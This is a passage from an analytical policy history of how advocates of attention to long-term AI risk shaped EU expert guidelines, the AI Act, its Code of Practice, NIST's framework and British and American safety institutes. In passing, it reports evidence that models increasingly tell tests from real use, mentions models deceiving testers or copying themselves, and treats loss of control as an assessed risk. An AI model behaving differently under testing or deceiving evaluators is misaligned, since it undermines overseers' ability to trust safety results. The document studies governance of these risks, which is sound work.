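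The final guidelines kept a short paragraph calling for regular assessment of long-term concerns, but it names none. The examples moved to the footnote, which says that some members took them seriously and many others did not. The explanation of how an AGI might lose its alignment was cut. Klöver and Fanta slightly overstate the change when they report that the section "disappeared completely" from the final version, as does Metzinger when he writes that the guidelines "ignore long-term risks", in a newspaper article excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*.

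This was still a large loss, because the final text mentioned that some people worried about advanced AI but left out the draft's explanation of why someone might.

### Who removed what

Metzinger blamed industry for weakening the guidelines. He accused companies of "ethics washing", meaning holding ethical debates to delay or prevent regulation. Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC, also a member, supports his account of the red lines. She told Klöver and Fanta that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the technology lobby DigitalEurope, had made sure the term was removed. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment to them.

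The final text contains a weaker substitute for a red line. It says that some fundamental rights are absolute, and that nobody should develop or use a system in a form that allows no ethically acceptable trade-off. Metzinger acknowledges this in his slides. But the rule leaves companies to decide when it applies to their products, whereas a red line would have named the forbidden use.

Industry pressure does less to explain what happened to the longer-term passage. Smuha says that on AGI the division between members "often did not at all reflect the stakeholder groups". Klöver and Fanta attribute the strongest opposition to two academics, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who they say threatened to withdraw if the concerns stayed in. Their article names no source for this and quotes neither academic. Smuha does not mention a threat, but as a former coordinator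 she might have preferred to leave it out. Floridi had argued in a 2016 *Aeon* essay, "Should we be afraid of AI?", that true AI was utterly implausible. This gave him a reason to object to the passage, but it is not evidence that he threatened to leave.

Both main witnesses also had a stake in how the events were described, since Metzinger had lost the argument and Smuha had helped run the process Metzinger criticised. Their accounts are compatible if industry members were mainly responsible for removing the red lines, while a more mixed group, including people who worked on AI ethics, opposed the passage on AGI.

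### Why consensus favours deletion

Under its rules of procedure, the group was to adopt documents by consensus and vote only if consensus proved impossible. Smuha presents this as a protection, since no interest group could impose its views on the others. The arrangement also gave every member something close to a veto over contested text.

Suppose that each of $n$ members has an independent chance $q$ of refusing to accept a passage. The chance that nobody refuses is

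$$(1-q)^n$$

Smuha mentions another Commission expert group that had nine members. The hypothetical numbers below show how much group size matters.

| Chance that a given member refuses | Passage survives with 9 members | Passage survives with 52 members |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91% | 59% |
| 5% | 63% | 7% |
| 10% | 39% | 0.4% |

If each member of a group of 52 independently had a 10% chance of rejecting a sentence, about five would object on average. They would almost certainly block the sentence under strict consensus but be outvoted under majority rule. Real members influence one another, and most will accept sentences they dislike, so the sentence's true chance of being accepted is higher than this calculation implies. Still, a large and varied group has a strong incentive to replace a specific warning with a vague one.

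The rules allowed a vote as a last resort, so a single objector could not formally block anything, but a threat to resign could still be effective. The Commission had chosen a broad group to give the guidelines broad authority, and resignations by well-known members over the text would have damaged that authority even if the chair had won the vote.

Supporters of the passage could also have threatened to leave, but their threat would have been less believable. Opponents got what they wanted if the passage was removed, whereas supporters who wrecked the guidelines in protest would have lost both the passage and everything else they liked in the document. Metzinger thought the guidelines were better than anything in the United States or China, which gave him a good reason to sign.

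The earlier vote-buying example suggested that consensus makes a clause hard to secure but easy to defend once it is in the text. A clause in a draft does not yet have that protection. In the EU case, the longer-term passage had survived six months of discussion and appeared in a published document, but the members still had to agree on the whole text again in March.

The short schedule also made the passage on AGI more likely to be deleted. The group had six months to produce a first draft and nine to finish, while also working on its policy recommendations. It wanted to test its practical checklist before publishing but couldn't, so it persuaded the Commission to run a trial with companies and other organisations until December 2019. This gave the members more than a year to improve the checklist. A trial could not have helped keep the passage on AGI, because nobody had an AGI system to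 test.

Members on the losing side could also have refused to sign and written a dissenting opinion, but nobody did. The first page of the guidelines says that members do not necessarily agree with every statement, which made it easier to sign. A dissent could have kept the argument about alignment on the official record, but it might also have lost the dissenter goodwill in the upcoming talks on policy recommendations.

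### Life after adoption

The Commission had about 700 active expert groups at the time and did not have to follow their advice. It rarely issues a formal policy statement about a group's report, yet it welcomed these guidelines within weeks. Consensus had weakened the text but made it easier to adopt. Smuha thinks the Commission welcomed the guidelines so quickly partly because the group's varied membership had already dealt with many of the objections that the Commission's own departments would have raised.

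The EU group's wording also spread to other bodies. Several of its members, along with the Commission, sat on the expert group that prepared the OECD's principles. The OECD adopted the term "trustworthy AI", and in June 2019 the G20 countries, including China and Russia, expressed support for principles drawn from the OECD's. One of the EU group's seven requirements was "technical robustness and safety", which covers resistance to attack and fallback plans. People concerned about advanced AI also want these protections, which gained more acceptance as ordinary safety requirements than the argument about AGI did.

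The members had less influence than their text. In February 2020 the Commission published a White Paper on AI, its first outline of possible legislation. Metzinger and another member, Mark Coeckelbergh, complained in Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* that officials had written it without direct input from the group and before seeing its final results. Members learned of it from the press. The Commission had also ignored their proposal for 720 university chairs in AI ethics. The two concluded that the group's few ethicists had been "nothing but a fig leaf". The Commission counts the White Paper among the initiatives that used the group's recommendations. Both accounts can be true, since officials can use a group's reports without consulting its members.

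### Later groups with different rules

Since 2023, governments have set up several groups in which a single member has less power to remove a risk from the text.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about losing control of AI, has co-chaired the OECD's expert group on AI futures. For an OECD report published in November 2024, members ranked a long list of possible benefits, risks and policies. Under this method, a sceptic can lower a risk's ranking but cannot remove it from the list. The ten priority risks include harm from inadequate methods of aligning AI systems with human values. The ten policy priorities include drawing "red lines", the term that EU experts had dropped six years earlier.

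The International AI Safety Report goes further in separating the writers from the people who might object. The British government commissioned it after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park and asked Yoshua Bengio to chair it. About 30 governments, the EU, the OECD and the UN nominated an advisory panel for the first full edition, published in January 2025. The panel commented on drafts, but the independent experts who wrote the report had full discretion over its content.

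That edition treated loss of control as a subject in its own right, defining it as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. It reported broad agreement that existing systems could not cause this, but disagreement about the next several years. Some experts found loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others considered it a modest risk that deserved attention because it would be so severe. The 2019 footnote had also recorded a disagreement, but in a single sentence and without reasons. The second edition, in February 2026, reported new evidence that models were more often able to tell a test from real use, which makes the results of safety tests harder to trust.

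The EU now has a second expert body, the scientific panel that the AI Act created to advise on general-purpose AI models. The Commission selects up to 60 members, who must be independent of AI providers. The panel can send the Commission's AI Office a "qualified alert" about a model that poses an identifiable risk at EU level. An alert must give facts and reasons, so a member who fears advanced AI in general must find evidence about a particular model. The Commission may then investigate but does not have to. The panel is much closer to enforcement than the 2018 group was, but an alert is a poor way to raise a danger that no existing model presents.

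At the UN, the Secretary-General recommended the members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, and the General Assembly appointed them. The United States objected, but it had no veto in the Assembly and could not stop the Panel. Governments do not negotiate the Panel's findings line by line, as they do with the summaries of the UN's climate reports. Bengio, who also co-chairs this panel, warned of catastrophic harm when it released its preliminary report in July 2026. The terms of the Global Dialogue, which first met in Geneva the same month, provide for a summary by its co-chairs rather than a negotiated declaration. Without a joint text, governments that reject the Panel's warnings cannot strike them out, but no government has to commit to acting on them either.

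### Access, procedure or evidence

People with a long-term risk perspective had a seat on the group in 2018, along with a drafter and outside experts, but still ended up with only a footnote. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, which Tallinn co-founded, notes that two of its researchers, Haydn Belfield and Shahar Avin, contributed advice to the group. In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2019) recalls working with Metzinger on late additions that the group did not adopt.

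Bengio and Russell, who have such concerns, have led later groups. A chair can influence a report's outline and the choice of its writers in a way that one member among 52 cannot. But governments may have chosen Bengio partly because the concern was already becoming respectable. He is one of the most cited scientists in the field, and in 2023 he began to warn publicly about severe risks from AI.

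Changes in procedure probably explain why disagreement now gets several paragraphs instead of a footnote, but they cannot be the whole explanation, because governments have since accepted strong language by consensus. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including China and the United States, agreed that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

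The most important change was probably in AI itself. The longer-term passage in the 2018 draft began with the claim that all current AI was specialised, which was a large part of the case for treating AGI as remote. The group met to revise the text on 14 February 2019, the day OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could attempt several tasks without being trained specifically for any of them. GPT-2 was too weak to change many minds. But by late 2023 millions of people had used far better general-purpose systems, so a member who called such systems unrealistic would have sounded out of date.

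Even so, "evidence" covers public attention and scientific reputation as well as measurements. When governments signed the Bletchley Declaration, they had seen impressive capabilities and heard warnings from famous scientists, but researchers had published little about models deceiving their testers. Attention and reputation may have mattered as much as measurements at that stage. Measurements became more important in the reports of 2025 and 2026. No group changed its membership, its procedure or its evidence while keeping the other two fixed, so any ranking of the three is partly a guess.

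The later reports also had an easier task. The EU group had to tell companies what to do, and a company could reasonably ask what it was supposed to do about AGI. The International AI Safety Report makes no policy recommendations, and the General Assembly told the UN Panel not to be prescriptive. Experts can more easily agree on how to describe a risk and the evidence for it than on what governments should do about it. The people who write laws and technical standards decide whether anyone has to act on that description.

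## Changing legal texts and standards while they are drafted

Unlike an expert group's report, which lawmakers can ignore, a statute can be enforced against companies with fines. In mid-2021 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American nonprofit concerned with existential risks, opened an office in Brussels to influence the EU's AI Act while legislators were still working on it. Its funders included Elon Musk and Jaan Tallinn, who had sat on the Commission's expert group, according to NEWS.am's summary of a Politico report. The office, which had a staff of three, opened too late to influence the Commission's proposal, published that April, but the part of the law that FLI came to care about most had not yet been written.

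### From intended uses to general-purpose systems

The Commission's proposal sorted AI systems by their intended use. It banned a few uses, such as scoring citizens on their behaviour, and classed others as high-risk, including many in education, policing and critical infrastructure. Before selling a high-risk system, a provider would have to complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the law's requirements.

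A language model that can write essays, screen job applicants and translate contracts has no single intended use, so the proposal barely covered it. A firm that turned the model into a recruitment tool would have to meet the high-risk rules, but the model's developer would not. The Commission knew this, since its officials saw no need to define general-purpose AI "as only high-risk use is regulated", according to minutes quoted in *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (Schyns, 2023), a report for the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory.

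In August 2021 Mark Brakel, FLI's director of European policy, asked in the *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* (2021) for an assessment of all of a system's intended uses and foreseeable misuses. Six researchers, including Haydn Belfield, who had advised the expert group, also commented that month. Their *Submission of Feedback to the European Commission's Proposal for a Regulation* (Clarke, Whittlestone and colleagues, 2021) welcomed the proposal but said the way officials identify high-risk systems might need to change over time.

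The first change to the text went against FLI's position. In November 2021 Slovenia, which was then chairing negotiations among member governments in the Council, added an article to exclude "general purpose AI systems". Such systems "should not trigger any of the requirements", Science|Business reported. But the article also introduced the term into the draft, which gave anyone who wanted to regulate these systems a provision to amend.

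*General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (Future of Life Institute, 2022), published that May, contains FLI's own amendments, written as four draft articles that a legislator could copy. Providers of general purpose AI would have to fully meet the Act's accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity rules for high-risk systems, and meet the other high-risk rules as far as possible. They would also have to assess foreseeable misuse, and an outside body would check each system before it went on sale. FLI's argument was mostly about European business. Hundreds of applications may depend on one model, usually an American one, and a small European firm cannot inspect or repair a model that it rents.

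France had taken over the chair by then, and the same month it proposed that providers of general-purpose AI should ensure accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and maintain a risk management system. *FLI May 2022 Newsletter* (Jones, 2022) reported this under the heading "France backs major FLI position". France backed only part of that position, because its proposal let companies check their own systems. According to minutes obtained by Schyns, some governments welcomed the French text, while others wanted general-purpose AI left out of the law.

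Large companies wanted the duties to fall on whoever adapted a model to a particular use. Google told the Commission in July 2022 that general-purpose systems "are not themselves high-risk" and that their developers would find some of the rules difficult or impossible to meet. Microsoft saw no need for a special section. In September the US government made much the same case to the Council in an unofficial paper.

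Smaller firms were divided. The software lobby BSA, which Microsoft helped to create, organised a letter against the rules. Allied for Startups, whose sponsors include Google and Meta, signed it. The European Digital SME Alliance advised its members not to sign, because exempting the model developers would leave small firms with the cost of complying. In November, Mozilla (2022) raised the same concern.

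Ministers adopted the Council's final compromise text on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Some high-risk requirements would apply to general-purpose AI, but only after the Commission had studied the matter and set the details in an implementing act (detailed rules adopted under an existing law). Schyns expected this to take at least a year and a half. Article 4c also exempted providers whose instructions excluded all high-risk uses, unless they had reason to expect misuse.

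### Parliament, the start-ups and the December deal

The European Parliament had not settled its position when ChatGPT appeared. The Greens and the Left wanted any system with indeterminate uses to count as high-risk. The centre-right European People's Party proposed a limited conformity assessment, and the conservative ECR group wanted general-purpose systems exempted unless someone used them for a regulated purpose.

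In March 2023 Parliament's lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, proposed treating systems that write complex texts without human oversight as high-risk. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023), members registered 67 meetings about AI with lobbyists that month, the most of any month that year up to October. Researchers who work mainly on present harms, including Timnit Gebru, then published a brief arguing that general-purpose AI should not be exempt. It had more than 50 signatories, according to the AI Now Institute.

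Parliament's position of June 2023 took a middle course. It created a category of "foundation models", meaning models trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks, and gave their developers duties without automatically classing the models as high-risk. Under a new Article 28b, developers would have to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. Developers of generative models would also have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training.

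*FLI Position Paper* (Brakel and Uuk, 2023) supported the duties but objected to the category they applied to, warning that companies might avoid the rules by selling a model only as a finished product and refusing to let other firms build on it. It called for the same duties for all general-purpose systems, assessment by outsiders, and deletion of the Council's Article 4c. It also proposed requiring developers to carry out "know-your-customer" checks, as banks do, to learn how their clients were using a model. It urged legislators to settle these matters in the law itself instead of leaving them to the Commission.

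Parliament, the Council and the Commission then negotiated a single text in closed talks known as trilogues. Microsoft asked them to remove references to independent experts and to exempt models that a company had not placed on the market. Meta sent governments a 134-page table with its own wording for dozens of provisions. In October the negotiators considered a special tier for "very capable" models, with regular outside vetting. Microsoft endorsed a focus on the most capable models, while Google wanted the tier rejected.

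The most effective opposition came from inside Europe. Former employees of Google and Meta founded Mistral AI in Paris in May 2023, and Cédric O, a former French digital minister, became an adviser. He helped organise a letter in which 150 European companies complained of disproportionate costs and liability. *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*, a Social Europe article by Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, says O played a key role in turning the French government against regulating foundation models. Germany also had an AI start-up, Aleph Alpha. In November, France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct instead of binding duties for foundation models, and Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting.

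France had changed sides in eighteen months. While it had no large developer of its own, France could easily accept FLI's argument that the burden should fall on American developers.

The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023 after a 36-hour session that *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) calls unprecedented. The final Act drops the term "foundation model" and regulates "general-purpose AI models" in two tiers. All providers must document their models, inform the firms that build on them, follow copyright law and summarise their training content, though open-source developers are exempt from some of these duties. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also run tests, including adversarial ones, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect their models against theft.

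One of the Act's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles) lists possible examples of such risks, including help with biological or chemical weapons, models that copy themselves, and problems of control related to a model's alignment with human intent. Less than five years earlier, members of the Commission's expert group had cut an explanation of how an AI might lose its alignment.

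### Who changed the text?

FLI got some of what it wanted and lost most of the stricter measures.

| What FLI asked for | What the final Act contains |
|---|---|
| Duties in the law itself | Yes, with many details left to a code of practice |
| Assessment of risks, including misuse | Yes, for models with systemic risk |
| No exemption for excluding high-risk uses | Yes, for models; the Council's clause is gone |
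| Approval by an outside body before sale | No |
| Know-your-customer checks | No |
| The same duties for all general-purpose AI | No, there are two tiers |
| An independent EU agency | Partly; the AI Office is a department of the Commission |

A request may have succeeded for reasons other than advocacy. According to *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*, a Silicon Continent article by critics of the law, the Commission's main drafter, Gabriele Mazzini, blames ChatGPT for "enormous time pressure". Legislators also wanted a result before the 2024 elections. Kai Zenner, who advised the centre-right negotiator Axel Voss, told GZERO Media, "We wanted to be first with a flashy AI law".

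The release of ChatGPT can explain much of what happened in 2023, but very little of what happened before. France proposed its duties six months before the release. Member states' ambassadors approved the Council's text on 18 November 2022, twelve days before the release, and ministers adopted it unchanged. Mozilla Foundation staff had already called the question "hotly debated", using GPT-3 and the image generator DALL·E as their examples.

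FLI's claim to have influenced the Council is plausible on timing, since FLI was campaigning for the change from the summer of 2021. Zenner described its staff as pragmatic and praised their legal and technical knowledge. His employer often favoured lighter rules than FLI did, so his praise carries more weight than an ally's would. But FLI reported this success in its own newsletter, which is weak evidence, and nobody has published a French document that credits FLI.

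The similar wording doesn't settle the matter either, because the Council and FLI may both have taken it from the Slovenian draft. The Council's definition, which AlgorithmWatch quotes, refers to "generally applicable functions such as image and speech recognition", and FLI's proposal of May 2022 has nearly the same phrase. But FLI was revising language already in circulation, and even the number of its main article, 4a, followed a French plan to move the provision there.

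Other campaigners wanted much the same thing. The Dutch group ALLAI had warned in early 2022 that leaving out general-purpose AI would burden small firms, and FLI cited ALLAI's paper. Open Future's *Future of Life Institute open letter for the inclusion of GPAI* (2022) describes a letter from October 2022, before ChatGPT's release, in which ten civil society organisations, including the digital rights groups EDRi and Access Now, argued for duties on developers. If all these groups were pushing in the same direction, the outcome might have been the same without any one of them. National interest is another explanation for the French proposal, and the later reversal fits it well.

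Several kinds of evidence would help to separate these explanations:

- French working papers from the winter of 2021–22 could show when officials decided to regulate general-purpose AI and whose drafts they had on their desks.
- Successive versions of Parliament's text from late 2022 could show whether its negotiators already planned duties for developers before the release of ChatGPT.
- FLI's other campaigns could show how it does when no famous product helps.

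There is a little evidence of the last kind. The Commission's proposal banned manipulative AI only if it used "subliminal" techniques, and FLI wanted a wider ban. Tudorache took up the idea before ChatGPT had much effect on the talks, and the final Act also covers "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". Other groups wanted a wider ban too, but the outcome suggests that FLI could at least pick changes that legislators were willing to make.

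It seems most likely that FLI and its allies helped make general-purpose AI a subject of debate in 2022, and that ChatGPT then made it politically difficult to exempt developers. FLI was one of the few groups with a draft ready when the policy window opened. Its access to Parliament was modest. By mid-January 2023, members had recorded 1,012 meetings on AI with 551 lobbyists, and FLI was not among the ten most frequent visitors, though many members do not have to report their meetings.

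In February 2023, by contrast, Corporate Europe Observatory called the postponement of the issue a win for large technology companies. In November it wrote that they had largely succeeded in preventing requirements for foundation models, but the deal a month later contained binding ones. The companies did keep out compulsory approval by independent bodies.

### The 10²⁵ threshold

To decide which models pose systemic risk, the Act starts from the amount of computation used in training. It presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" if training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications of numbers. A common approximation for the total is

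$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and $D$ is the number of tokens, or pieces of words, in the training data. The 6 comes from how training works. For each token, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition to make a prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much, which brings the total to six. In models that activate only some of their parameters for each token, $N$ counts only the active ones.

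A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens needs

$$6 \times (7\times10^{10}) \times (1.5\times10^{13}) = 6.3\times10^{24}$$

operations and falls below the threshold. With 400 billion parameters and the same data, the total is $3.6\times10^{25}$, which is above it. Meta's Llama 3 family of 2024 contained models of roughly both sizes.

Regulators like this measure because a developer can estimate it before training begins, when nobody can yet test what the model will do. But it is a crude measure of danger, because better training methods let developers reach the same ability with less computation. If the amount needed halved every year, for example, a developer could match a model at the threshold after two years with $2.5\times10^{24}$ operations and avoid the presumption. Using more computation when a model answers questions can also improve its performance without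 adding to the training total.

The negotiators allowed for this in several ways. A company whose model exceeds the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, but can argue that the model does not pose systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on criteria such as the model's abilities, its number of users and the quality of its training data. An alert from the Act's scientific panel can prompt such a decision.

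The Commission can also change the number through a delegated act, a measure that amends limited parts of a law without a new legislative process. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. By comparison, the original Act took more than three years to pass. The Commission holds this power for five years at a time, and it renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal.

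Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct, which suits a risk that nobody can measure well. Legislators only had to agree that very capable models deserve extra scrutiny, and that judgment is likely to last longer than any estimate of how much computation makes a model dangerous. Officials can adjust the computation threshold without reopening the whole law. Reopening it would give companies a chance to contest the law's duties as well as the threshold.

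The Commission could also use this power to raise the threshold until it covers only a few models. Silicon Continent points out that the Act already lets the Commission suspend large parts of the law by reclassifying systems, and regrets that the Commission has not done so.

### The Code of Practice and the Omnibus

The Act does not specify how companies should test a model or reduce a systemic risk in practice. They can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which independent experts drafted between autumn 2024 and summer 2025 with comments from around a thousand participants. Yoshua Bengio chaired one of the groups working on safety.

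The lobbying resumed at once. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential paper in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". Meyer (2025) reported in March that legislators who had worked on the Act feared the EU would weaken it under American pressure. The US government sent the Commission a critical letter in April, and the Commission missed its 2 May deadline.

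Some of the Act's negotiators, including Benifei, objected that the draft had made assessing several risks to fundamental rights and democracy "entirely voluntary", according to Eunews. The final Code, published in July 2025, requires companies that sign it to examine four risks in every model with systemic risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Companies have more freedom to decide which other risks matter. Officials denied that industry had watered down the text, SpaceWar reported.

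People with a long-term risk perspective did better in the Code of Practice than in the Act. Loss of control, which the Act mentions in a recital, is on the Code's list of risks that signatories must assess. The Code also includes a limited form of the outside assessment that FLI had failed to get in 2023. Signatories must let independent evaluators test their most capable models unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find a qualified evaluator. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that do not sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they comply.

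The duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model, order a company to reduce a risk and, if necessary, restrict the model or have it withdrawn from the market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on sale before August 2025 must comply by August 2027.

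A case from spring 2026 shows the reach and limits of these rules. Anthropic had decided against a general release of its Mythos model because it could find and exploit software vulnerabilities. Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101* reports that the company, a signatory of the Code, briefed the Commission on the model's abilities. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain argued that the Act gave the AI Office a legal basis for some oversight of Mythos if Anthropic planned to deploy it in the EU. The legal basis is much less certain for models that stay inside a company, which Microsoft had asked to have exempted in 2023.

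Meanwhile, the Commission proposed changes to the older part of the law in the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments published in November 2025. The proposal was partly a response to technical standards that were well behind schedule. If a company follows an official European standard, its high-risk system is legally presumed to comply with the Act, so the people who write the standard largely decide what the law requires.

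Standards committees are also difficult for small organisations to influence. An anonymous participant told Corporate Europe Observatory that members need to put in hours every week, which most NGOs cannot spare, and that some of the consultants on the committees do not have to reveal their clients. This is one person's account, but the claim about time is plausible, and such a workload favours organisations that can keep specialists on a committee for years.

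The first attempt to agree on the Omnibus failed in spring 2026 because negotiators disagreed about rules for machinery and medical devices. They later reached a deal, and the amendments took effect on 27 July. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amendments postpone the high-risk duties, most of which had been due that August, to December 2027 and August 2028. They also ban AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from December 2026. They keep the main duties for general-purpose models and the $10^{25}$ threshold, and the Commission's new powers began on time.

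Legislators delayed the high-risk rules the Commission had designed in 2021 but kept the general-purpose AI rules that negotiators had added late and in a hurry. One likely reason is that the general-purpose rules affect few companies, most of which had already signed the Code and adapted to it. The high-risk rules would have affected thousands of firms that had not started to comply, many of them European, with governments that could defend their interests. If this is right, a clause that affects few companies may last longer than one that affects many, regardless of when it is added.

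### Catastrophic risk in a voluntary framework

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops measurements and technical standards, revised its AI Risk Management Framework in public throughout 2022. The framework is voluntary and advises organisations on how to identify, measure and manage AI risks.

NIST invited comments on successive drafts of its framework, and several groups used them to draw attention to severe risks. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, among others, asked NIST to include catastrophic risks explicitly. FLI's Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez made a more modest request for "AI loyalty", meaning that users should be able to tell whose interests a system serves. According to Jones, a journalist at Science Business noticed that the March 2022 draft did not address artificial general intelligence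 directly. Gutierrez still called the framework a first step towards changing what companies do, even if not the law.

NIST published the first version of its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework's passage on setting priorities advises that if a system presents unacceptable risks, such as when "catastrophic risks are present", its development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner" until people can manage the risks well enough.

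This sentence goes further than the AI Act in one respect, because the Act contains no general instruction to stop developing a dangerous model. American companies had little reason to oppose it, since each organisation decides for itself what counts as catastrophic and faces no penalty for deciding wrongly. Advocates can often get stronger wording into guidance than into law because guidance isn't binding, but that also makes the wording less effective.

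Voluntary guidance can gain some legal force if a legislature later refers to it. A Texas law in force since January 2026 gives companies a defence in some cases if they follow NIST's companion guide on generative AI or another recognised risk framework. The European Parliament also borrowed NIST's definition of AI for its own draft, Schyns reports, but not NIST's advice on catastrophic risk.

NIST's text is also easier to change than the AI Act. In July 2025 the Trump administration instructed the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The sentence on catastrophic risk was not on that list, but NIST could remove it without a vote in Congress.

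## Founding and staffing new public bodies

In November 2023 the US government announced a new unit within NIST, the US AI Safety Institute, in the same week that Britain launched its own. A new body appeals to people whose concerns older agencies have ignored. Its founders write the mandate, hire the first staff and decide what counts as a good test of an AI model, whereas someone who joins an established agency has to persuade officials who settled such matters years ago.

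Older institutions also resist new bodies that could take over part of their work. In October 2026 Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker of the US House of Representatives in January, declined to rule out a select panel on AI. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Semafor report that, after his party won the November elections, some incoming committee leaders lobbied against the panel to protect their own jurisdictions.

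Founders are free to shape a new body, but its position is weak. It usually starts without legal powers and depends on one powerful patron. If a minister can create it by announcement, the next minister can rename or close it the same way.

### Britain's taskforce and institute

In April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT, the British government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. In June it appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as chair. That spring he had argued in the *Financial Times* that companies should slow the race towards "God-like AI". He reported to the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, and to the technology secretary, which let him bypass much of the usual hierarchy.

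Hogarth wrote that when he arrived, the department had only one full-time researcher on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. Several of the people he recruited from universities and AI companies had a long-term risk perspective. Paul Christiano, who had founded the Alignment Research Center to study how to keep advanced AI under control, joined the advisory board with Yoshua Bengio. Jade Leung, a co-founder of the Centre for the Governance of AI, joined from OpenAI. The taskforce also hired outside groups that tested models for dangerous abilities, including the evaluation team at Christiano's centre.

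The advisory board also included the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and a deputy national security adviser. The security services therefore had reason to value the body Hogarth was building, whatever they thought about superintelligence.

Sunak used the Bletchley Park summit in November to turn the taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute. Under its founding document, the institute would test advanced AI systems, do basic safety research and share information, but it would not be a regulator. In Stix's terms it was an analyser, and companies had little reason to fight a body that could not fine them. Leicht (2024) observes in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* that new institutions generally meet much less resistance than new regulation, because most objections concern particular powers rather than the core mission.

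The institute had no legal powers, so it had to rely on companies' goodwill. Several leading developers agreed at Bletchley that governments could test their models before release, but Politico reported the following spring that most had not yet allowed it. Access improved later in 2024, when the British and American institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release.

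It is hard to say how much of this the long-term risk community caused. Sunak wanted Britain to play a leading role in a technology that had suddenly drawn wide attention, and he might have founded some kind of AI body anyway. The community contributed most clearly by supplying staff. By 2023, few researchers outside AI companies had tried to measure whether a model could deceive its testers or help someone make a weapon, and many of those who had were worried about catastrophe. The government wanted such tests within months, so it had to hire from this small group.

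### Who pays the staff

Advocates can also put people into existing public bodies. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, founded in the United States in 2022, trains people in technology policy and pays them to work in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Much of its early funding came from Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Muehlhauser led AI governance grants. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has placed scientists in Congress in the same way since 1973, because few offices there can afford a technical specialist.

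In October 2023 Politico reported that Horizon fellows were working for legislators and committees that dealt with AI, and that Open Philanthropy ultimately funded their salaries. The foundation had ties to companies these offices might regulate. It had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and one of its founders was married to the president of Anthropic. Critics feared that the fellows would shift attention from present harms to licensing rules that large developers could easily afford to follow.

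Horizon replied that it does not choose fellows for their opinions on AI risk or tell them what to recommend, and that the host offices direct their work. This may well be true, but a funder that pays for AI specialists rather than, say, housing specialists still influences what an office has time to think about. Horizon's reply also does little to answer the objection that citizens may receive advice from a senator's aide without knowing who pays the aide. Fellowship programmes could easily deal with that objection by publishing each placement and its funder.

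The British taskforce faced similar criticism. Hogarth had invested in Anthropic, whose models his staff would later test, though he had disclosed this in his newspaper essay. In March 2024 VentureBeat reported, citing anonymous sources, that some NIST employees were threatening to resign over the expected appointment of Christiano to the US institute, because they thought his links to effective altruism could compromise NIST's objectivity. The Commerce Department appointed him head of AI safety a month later.

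Such conflicts are hard to avoid when only a few hundred people can do the work and most of them have worked for an AI company or for an organisation with the same few donors. They still cause political problems. Leicht notes that when safety advocates and leading developers both wanted extensive model evaluations, opponents called the result regulatory capture, meaning that companies had shaped the rules to suit themselves. A founder who hires quickly from this small group gets expert staff but makes the new body easier to accuse of the same thing.

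### What outlasted the names

Three years is long enough to see whether some of these founding choices lasted, although governments have made this harder to judge by renaming nearly all of the bodies.

In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed Britain's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech, and announced a new team on the criminal use of AI, to be run with the Home Office. People who had hoped the institute would take a broad view of safety saw this as a loss.

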